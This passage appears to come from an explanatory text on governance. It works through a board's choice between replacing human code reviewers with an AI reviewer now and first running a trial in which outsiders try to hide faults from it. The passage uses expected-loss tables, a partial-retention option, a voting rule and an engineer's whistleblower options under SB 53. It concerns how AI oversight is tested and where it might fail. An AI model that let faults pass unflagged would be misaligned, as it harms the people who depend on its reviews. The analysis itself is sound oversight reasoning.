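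The panel agrees with her and recommends a three-month trial in which outsiders try to hide faults. The board must decide whether to wait for the results, using the rule for committing or waiting. It puts the chance that the reviewer is good enough at 0.8. The loss from a three-month delay would be 5 if the reviewer is good and zero if it is bad, because the company would then need the engineers anyway. The expected loss is therefore 4. The trial would have a 60 percent chance of exposing a bad reviewer. If the reviewer is bad and the company disperses the team, the company loses 10 and people outside it lose 30.

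| Plan | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse the team now | 2 | 8 |
| Wait for the trial | 4.8 | 7.2 |

A company would go ahead if it counted only its own losses, but wait if it counted everyone's. The manager can argue that a less careful rival will use the three months to pull ahead. If that raised the expected loss from delay from 4 to more than 4.8, going ahead would be better even counting everyone's losses. The board should therefore ask for evidence about the rival rather than accept the claim because it sounds plausible.

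The board could also move 40 engineers now and keep 20 to read a sample of the code. If that cut the total loss from a bad reviewer from 40 to 25, the expected loss to everyone would be 5 plus the cost of keeping the 20. That is better than waiting if keeping them costs less than 2.2. If the company's own loss fell in the same proportion, it would choose to keep them only if they cost less than 0.75. If the cost were between 0.75 and 2.2, an outside rule would have to make the company keep them.

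Suppose the board keeps the 20, runs the trial anyway, and requires four votes out of five before the last of them leave. The engineer would then have most of what she asked for. If she had objected to letting AI systems review each other's code at all, the panel could not have settled the matter, and the board would have owed her only a hearing and a reasoned reply. She could still take her concerns to California's attorney general, but it is unclear whether SB 53 protects a code reviewer who does so when the company has broken no law, and a court might have to decide.
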